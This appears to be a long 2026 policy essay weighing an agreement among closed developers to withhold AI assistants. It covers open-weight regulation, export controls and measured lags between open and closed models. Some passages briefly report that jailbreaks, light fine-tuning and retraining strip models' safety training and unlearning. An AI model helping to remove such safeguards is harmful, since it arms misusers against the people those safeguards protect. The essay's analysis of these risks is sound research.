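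The value of a partial reduction in use also depends on the harm. If 100 people each use an assistant to attempt a serious attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. With 50 people it is 4.9%, so halving their number nearly halves the risk. But if each has a 5% chance, halving their number only reduces the risk from 99.4% to 92.3%. Determined attackers are also the users most likely to switch to another model. A partial reduction would therefore do most for harms that accumulate person by person, such as dependence on a chatbot, because the people who stopped using assistants would mostly be casual users.

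Restraint by the leaders might also slow the developers trailing them, which would lengthen the delay and give open-weight hosts less to offer. *America First* suggests this could happen if Chinese developers learn from the outputs of public American models, but calls the idea speculation.

### Lost revenue and lost influence

The most serious objection is that firms that abstain would lose revenue that pays for research, including safety research, and would have less say in how other companies build assistants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can afford to slow down alone.

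Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes that reasoning. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

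Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks other companies and governments would probably see a company that slowed down alone as crying wolf, because a developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly enough that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial and other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might one day be the best way to "sound the alarm", but he does not want a company to commit to one in advance.

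*How to think about slowing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rates an immediate slowdown by one safety-conscious company as bad, because it would delay dangerous AI only slightly and make the company irrelevant. It rates a joint slowdown by all the leading companies in the critical period as great. A restriction agreement falls between these cases, since it would bind the main closed developers but not the companies that publish weights.

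When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He thinks this way of influencing rivals works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that left the assistant market could still set an example in coding or scientific tools, but it would find it harder to persuade rivals to adopt its way of responding to a suicidal user, and it would no longer see how people misuse assistants.

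These views come from people whose company earns money from assistants, as some readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter argued that companies help create political will, and that Anthropic could add to it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. On that view, abstaining is itself a way to influence others. The GPT-2 episode offers a little evidence on both sides, since OpenAI's caution swayed Leahy but not the other replicators.

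The weaker safeguards of open-weight assistants would matter most to an agreement to end mass use, because the people it was meant to protect could end up worse off. They would do less damage to an agreement to keep human models out of the most capable systems, since open-weight assistants would not be among those systems. But Moonshot and other open-weight developers that sell access to their own models would collect some of the lost revenue and could spend it on stronger models. That would shorten the lag between open-weight models and the most capable systems, and keeping human models out of those systems, slowing access and gaining time to prepare all depend on that lag.

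Signatories could reduce their exposure by making their restraint conditional. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out several schemes under which developers would stop work when tests revealed dangerous capabilities, including a collective agreement among companies and a legal requirement. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy already apply only when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An agreement to withhold assistants on those terms would protect the signatories from one another, but not from Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon unless those companies also joined.

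## Whether open-weight releases should be bound as well

A conditional pact among closed developers would leave Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon free to serve everyone the signatories turned away. One answer is to include those companies, so that nobody could publish the weights of a capable general-purpose assistant while the closed developers withheld theirs. No one has proposed exactly that agreement, but in 2026 American officials, companies and legislators argued about whether rules for the most capable models should cover open weights. Most of their arguments also apply to a restriction agreement.

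### Why an agreement might need to cover published weights

Binding open-weight developers as well could not remove the models already public, since nobody can withdraw published weights, but it could keep better ones from being released. In the earlier example, closed models gain 12 points a year on some test and open-weight models trail them by 6. If only the closed developers hold back, the public's best assistant is still 6 points behind their internal systems after two years. If open-weight developers also stop publishing on the first day, the public's best assistant stays where it was while the internal systems gain 24 points, so the gap grows to 30. People who hold the old weights could narrow it a little by training them further.

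Binding open-weight releases as well would therefore matter a great deal to an agreement meant to slow public access or gain time. It would do much less to end mass use, because the models already online are good enough that people would keep talking to them.

Several people in the 2026 debate want rules to cover open weights for safety reasons. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He says this testing would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to take part, and he thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. A writer in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use to acceptable levels. Zvi Mowshowitz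 argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone post any model on Hugging Face, whatever the government decides.

None of them objects to ordinary assistants. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A downloadable chatbot that offers companionship but can't help someone poison people would pass the tests he proposes, so those who want fewer people talking to chatbots would need a much broader rule than anyone in Washington has suggested.

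### What developers can do before release

Before release, a developer can still decide who gets a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on how to use that control. It is a voluntary scheme that the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November. Under the scheme, a developer sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone. It releases green models in full and suspends the release of red ones. It restricts or stages the release of yellow models, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or by selling access from its own servers while it evaluates the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot take it back, and protection depends on other people's defences.

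To place a model, engineers train it to drop its refusals and then measure what it can do, because a downloader could do the same. They consider that capability, who might exploit it and where the model might run, and weigh these against society's ability to absorb the harm. An open release reaches every kind of user at once, so Tse and colleagues would treat a given ability as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed model. They also compare the model with what people can already get, since a model that only repeats cheap, accessible capabilities adds little risk.

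A restriction agreement would change that last comparison. If the public could no longer use closed assistants, a middling open-weight model might be the best assistant available, and publishing it would add more than it does today. A developer that followed the scheme honestly might then have to withhold models it would now release without much thought.

Some developers limited or delayed what they released in 2026. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

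Measures inside the model are less dependable. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Researchers have also defeated "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material from the training data holds up much better because downloaders cannot recover knowledge the model never learned, though they can still paste the missing information into a prompt.

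Filtering training data suits narrow subjects such as virology. It would be hard to use against general assistance, because a model trained on enough text to write good code can usually discuss a divorce too. A newer method trains separate abilities into separate modules, so the developer could leave some out of the release, but researchers have shown it to work only at small scale.

### What repositories and hosts can do

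Sites that store model files, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, could check the identity of downloaders, limit some models to approved users or refuse to host them. This would stop people who want a model only if it is easy to find, but anyone who already had a copy could still share it elsewhere, and a site in another country might not apply the same rules.

Modified versions make the work harder. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload altered copies. Researchers can sometimes infer which model a copy descends from, or find a watermark in its weights, but a determined uploader can defeat both methods. An article in Just Security argues that identity checks like those needed for export controls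 would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

Ordinary users' access is easier to control through hosts, because few of them have the hardware to run the largest models. A rule for hosts could cut off most casual users of Kimi K3.1 Pro in a day. It would not reach firms with their own servers, hosts abroad that accept foreign cards, or students running smaller models on laptops. Drafters would also have to specify which requests hosts must refuse, because the same model can be used to check code or to talk about loneliness.

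A control on hosted models can cut off users it was not aimed at. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). For an open-weight model, the department would have to send a similar order to each host separately.

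### The summer dispute in Washington

The US government came close to directly limiting foreign models after Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes in its architecture, not from distillation. According to a Lawfare article, the administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

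Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that the two companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought more scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. That same day, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration opposing a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

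Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared training data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a real problem, but wanted narrow legal remedies that would not restrict ordinary distillation. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

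In a statement that was partly a reply, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Forbidding business use would do more to support an agreement to withhold general-purpose assistants, since legitimate businesses offer assistants to the public.

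The open-weight side won the argument over testing. At a closed meeting on August 4, the White House told American companies that its new review of frontier models would leave out Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. The review is voluntary and the administration had no plans to publish its rules, so the exemption removed little that anyone could have enforced, but it did show that the government leaned toward the open-weight side.

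Bills in Congress also leave open weights mostly unrestricted. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would license independent organisations to check whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, according to a press release from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill. It would also create an emergency shutdown power and override state laws. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, wrote that its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds of revenue and AI spending, and he thought it would leave open models unrestricted in practice. The first analysis he saw reached a similar conclusion but criticised the bill because a regulator could move the thresholds.

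Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down or cut off its customers. Mowshowitz reads it as covering only hosted models, which would exclude open-weight developers because they have nothing to switch off.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the administration had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over the alleged distillation. Congress has been more willing to restrict what the government buys. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and a Senate defence bill would extend a Pentagon ban to "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling a restricted one. Neither bill was law. A restriction agreement that covered weights would need a similar definition,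 or a company could slightly modify a restricted model and rename it.

### Limits from Beijing and on computing power

China has proposed stronger controls on the release of its own models than the United States has placed on their use. On October 16 its Ministry of Commerce published a draft rule that would require an export licence for the core technology, including weights, of any model that meets one of three criteria: more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best on a public ranking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no Chinese model released by October 20 was thought to have reached the training threshold, while four had passed the parameter threshold. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies.

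The draft has large gaps. It excludes technology that is already public, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the plan in the state newspaper Global Times, says open-source releases would get automatic licences on filing. The rules were still a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). After the draft came out, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion threshold.

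Even a strict version of China's proposed export controls might not help a restriction agreement much. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls would not cover access through apps, websites and paid connections. A Chinese developer outside the agreement could therefore sell an assistant worldwide without releasing its weights, and users who lost their assistants under the agreement could switch to it.

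Controls on computing power apply before a model exists. A US rule in force since November 19 requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. A person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. A consultant told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that developers with more domestic hardware would suffer less. Such a rule can delay a developer's next model, but people can keep using the models it has already published.

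### The case for leaving open weights unbound

The signers of the July letter concede that open weights carry real risks but think restrictions would do more harm than the models. Parts of their argument apply directly to an agreement to withhold assistants.

Such an agreement would let a few companies decide that the public should do without a product that hundreds of millions of people use. If they were wrong about its harms, or had agreed for reasons of their own, open-weight models would let other people act on a different judgement. Users of Fable 5 saw the value of an alternative in June, when a government wrote to one company and ended their access. The signers of the letter argue more generally that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may not notice when those models go wrong. On this view, leakage is a safeguard against the signatories'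 own mistakes, and extending the agreement to open weights would remove it.

Competition supports the same conclusion. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the claim that free models will destroy the investment needed for better ones. Customers who still want the most capable systems will pay for them, and those who switch to free ones have decided that the difference isn't worth the price. The argument is weaker where closed companies spend revenue on things customers don't pay for directly, such as safety research.

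Some users have reason to run a model themselves. Privacy may prevent a hospital or law firm from sending its records to an outside company, and a clinic with a poor internet connection cannot depend on a distant server. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Even a low-priced host that made good promises about data would not serve these users as well as their own copy.

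Researchers also need the weights, because many study what happens inside a model when it answers a question, which they cannot do through a chat window. Outsiders with a copy can check a developer's claims, look for bias and attack the model as a criminal would. A ban on capable general-purpose releases would leave much of this work to the companies' own staff. That would be awkward for anyone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about what systems learn from people, because independent researchers would have fewer such systems to examine.

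Open-weight models can also help users whom large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of the most dangerous models, but they also argue that open weights make it easier to adapt AI to languages with little written material and to local conditions that closed developers may not think worth the cost. If new releases stopped, a community that depends on such a model could keep using its current copy but would have no equivalent to switch to.

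Defenders of open weights worry about testing requirements as well as bans. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that Anthropic's position would take away everything that makes open models good. A long evaluation would burden a university group more than a large company. If testers required safeguards that no downloader could remove, they would have to reject nearly every capable model with present methods.

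Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Some Americans want more open-weight releases because they fear that Chinese ones will otherwise become the standard. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. It also cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open publication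 alone does not explain the weakness.

The leading American companies want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes that Congress grant it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, and hosts would compete to offer them cheaply. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since a release has to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

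This would be a step backwards for supporters of a restriction agreement, because each scheduled release would increase the capabilities available to anyone through open weights. But their own agreement would need the same legal protection. Congress could in principle instead protect only companies that withheld their assistants. It seems unlikely to do so while its members see open weights as an area of competition with China.

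### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of the dispute is about facts that testing could help settle. The signers of the July letter believe that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more. Both could be right about different dangers, since a company can repair a software flaw in days but a new vaccine takes far longer. The two sides also disagree about whether developers can build safeguards that survive release. Most safeguards so far have not survived, though filtering the training data has worked best. Whether China would join a common testing system is a political question. The November scheme, which a Chinese company helped write, is modest evidence of some common ground.

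Some disagreements would remain even with better evidence. When a release cannot be undone, one side thinks the developer should have to show that it is safe, while the other thinks the government should have to show that it is dangerous. People also disagree about how much privacy and independence to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. An agreement to end mass use would raise an even harder question, because enforcing it against open weights would mean telling adults which harmless conversations they may have with programs on their own computers.

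## How far open models trail closed ones

Three of the four purposes an agreement could serve depend on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 run from under two months to about eleven months. The analysts mostly agree on each model's test scores but differ over which tests to count and how close two scores must be to match. Some measure how far behind open models are now, while others forecast when they will catch up.

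### How to compute a lag

The simplest method subtracts two release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied it to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines their results on hard benchmarks into a score from 0 to 100. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and it scored 51. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5. The dates are 103 days apart, so the lag is 3.4 months. For an open model with score S and release date D,

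lag = D − T(S),

where T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored S or higher.

Of 324 open models, yaroslavvb found 23 that beat every earlier open model. These trailed closed models by between 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The method does not measure how far closed models have advanced in the meantime. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, nine points higher.

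Closed models come out weeks or months apart, so an open model's score usually falls between two of them. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were then 49 and 37 days old, for a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, K3's preliminary score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting smooth curves to all the leading releases, instead of comparing K3 with its neighbours, gave longer lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months on the two indexes.

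So K3's lag differed by three months or more depending on the index. Tasks for agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 objects that the index doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is. scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which may be more relevant to someone choosing an assistant.

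All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is now. A company deciding whether to withhold a new model needs a forecast of how long an open model will take to match it. scaling01 made such a forecast by extending the trend of Chinese models until it reached the estimated ECI of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The forecast date was March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai are steeper and gave about eight and a half to nine months. The uncertainty intervals around these forecasts together range from under seven months to over fourteen.

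The forward figure exceeds the backward one when a closed model is a big advance over earlier ones, or when open models improve more slowly than closed ones. A backward average also leaves out closed models that no open model has yet matched, and those could have the longest lags.

Analysts must also decide what date to assign a closed model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, its publicly available relative, Fable 5, came out 114 days later. Dating closed models from the end of training would therefore add months to many lags.

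The date from which to measure the lag depends on the agreement's purpose. If the aim is to slow public access, the lag starts when the public could first use the closed model. If the aim is to give researchers time with the most capable systems, the lag also includes the months of private use before that.

### Why eight points is not four months

Epoch's figures come from a method called item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same results. On the ECI, each AI model has a capability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is

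1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch can then place two models on one scale even if they did not take all the same tests.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average gap between the best closed and best open scores on the same day was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

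The two 2026 numbers look inconsistent. The best closed models have gained 14 to 15 points a year on this index, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from the phrase "not significantly better". Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model scores 150 and two older closed models score 150 and 153. If the open model beat the 153 model in 10% of recalculations, Epoch would date the lag from the 153 model, although the open model is probably a little worse. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the lag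 rose to six months. The small remaining difference probably arises because closed models improve in jumps rather than steadily.

Six months is closer to the ordinary meaning of "matching". Four months is the time after which benchmark scores no longer clearly distinguish the models, though users may still notice a difference.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The first average covers almost three years, but the second average covers only five months, so one or two strong releases could change it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and a longtime supporter of open software, reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the ECI gap was 5 points on September 1, after K3's release. It also warns that the gap resets with every release cycle.

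### Public and private benchmarks

A developer can train its model on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark. If it does not filter its training data carefully, the model may even learn the benchmark's questions. Epoch warns that this may make its estimate of the lag too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested in April. DeepSeek reported that the model was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

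CAISI used nine benchmarks for the model, including two whose questions DeepSeek could not easily have seen. One is PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting a program in another language. The other is the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The weaknesses showed mainly on those two and on a test of hacking challenges:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
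|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Math Tournament 2025 (public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined these results with others into a chess-style rating, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

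CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, but its precautions make the result hard to dismiss. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on one test, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the result.

The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), programs that GLM-5.2 ported for PortBench passed 42% of the hidden tests, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. All these models scored above 95% on three public mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer separate them.

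A broader analysis covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave them about 110 lags. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

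The analysts list several reasons for caution. Some of the older scores are the developers' own. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose errors can lower the scores unnoticed. OpenAI also had access to some material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. An AI model also made the first judgement about which data points to accept. Still, CAISI avoided outside hosts and estimated a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro, at the lower end of the range from private tests.

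Cloutier and colleagues report the opposite trend. They divide the recent history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

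Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and six months is well over half of 8.5. Cloutier and colleagues also use a small set of popular benchmarks for each era, and they acknowledge that developers can train towards public ones. Their results also depend on their starting point. In the 17-benchmark analysis, R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had set only 4.3 months earlier. By Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, open models did not catch up until an updated R1 came out four months later.

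### Cyber tasks and long tasks

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking, because the lag is how long defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on the main network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

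AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks. AISI gives the network results less weight because there were fewer networks and because a model can get stuck on them through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

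GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods, because several groups tested it:

| Tester | What it measured | Closed model of similar ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, several benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
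| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

For one model, the longest of these estimates is twice the shortest. The British and American government estimates for hacking agree where their methods are similar.

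AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 soon provided a partial test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control of the program 20 times on average, while K3 never did. The agencies did not say how many months K3 lagged behind.

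In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model and by then the strongest open one on Epoch's cyber index. That is longer than most of AISI's July range, as expected if April's jumps had widened the gap. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough. GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite the lag. In a test that Epoch published later that month, it turned security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

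Mozilla instead measured the lag by task length. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla fitted a lag of about 4.4 months to METR's data. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every d months, a lag of L months means they handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open models do. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and doubling time of 5.5 months give a ratio of 1.74. Mozilla puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would manage tasks of about seven hours.

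The ratio is sensitive to the doubling time. If the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 reports, the same lag would make their tasks more than twice as long as those of open models. Mozilla also found that task length doubles faster for open models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. At Mozilla's rates, open models would catch up within a year, whereas scaling01's ECI trends never meet. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the forecast it implies is a good reason not to rely on it. These trends don't establish whether open models would keep up their pace if closed developers stopped.

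### Conversation and user preference

Very little of this testing involves talking to people. CAISI's suite for V4 Pro covered hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 tested agents or vision, and eight tested coding. AISI says not to infer anything about other abilities from its hacking results. A model could trail by eight months at porting software and by much less at explaining a tax form.

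The best direct evidence on users' tastes comes from Arena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for text and beat every closed model at designing website front ends. On this measure K3 was less than two months behind, unless an older closed model ranked above it, which can happen because the ranking depends on votes.

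Arena votes reward answers that look good on a quick read. They are weaker evidence of whether an assistant stays accurate over weeks of use. The voters are probably keener on AI than most people, and developers can tune a model's tone and layout to win votes. But first impressions matter a great deal to casual users, and open models do well on them.

Other comparisons favour the closed models. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that also ranks models with chess-style ratings, Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points. On the usual scale, a judge comparing the two would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Moonshot concedes that K3's conversational polish still trails. Mozilla also cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a text of about 750,000 words. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Someone who gives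 an assistant a year's correspondence might notice that weakness, though a person who asks one question at a time would not.

SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmark. The staff partly credit Anthropic's better tools, and also think benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Any preference that comes from the tools might fade if a host built equally good ones around an open model.

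In one test that resembles an ordinary request for help, Epoch shows models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and measures how well they reason about the assembly. In September, Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. That figure is approximate because the test has only 60 photographs from three pieces of furniture. But the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag made a large difference to how useful the help was.

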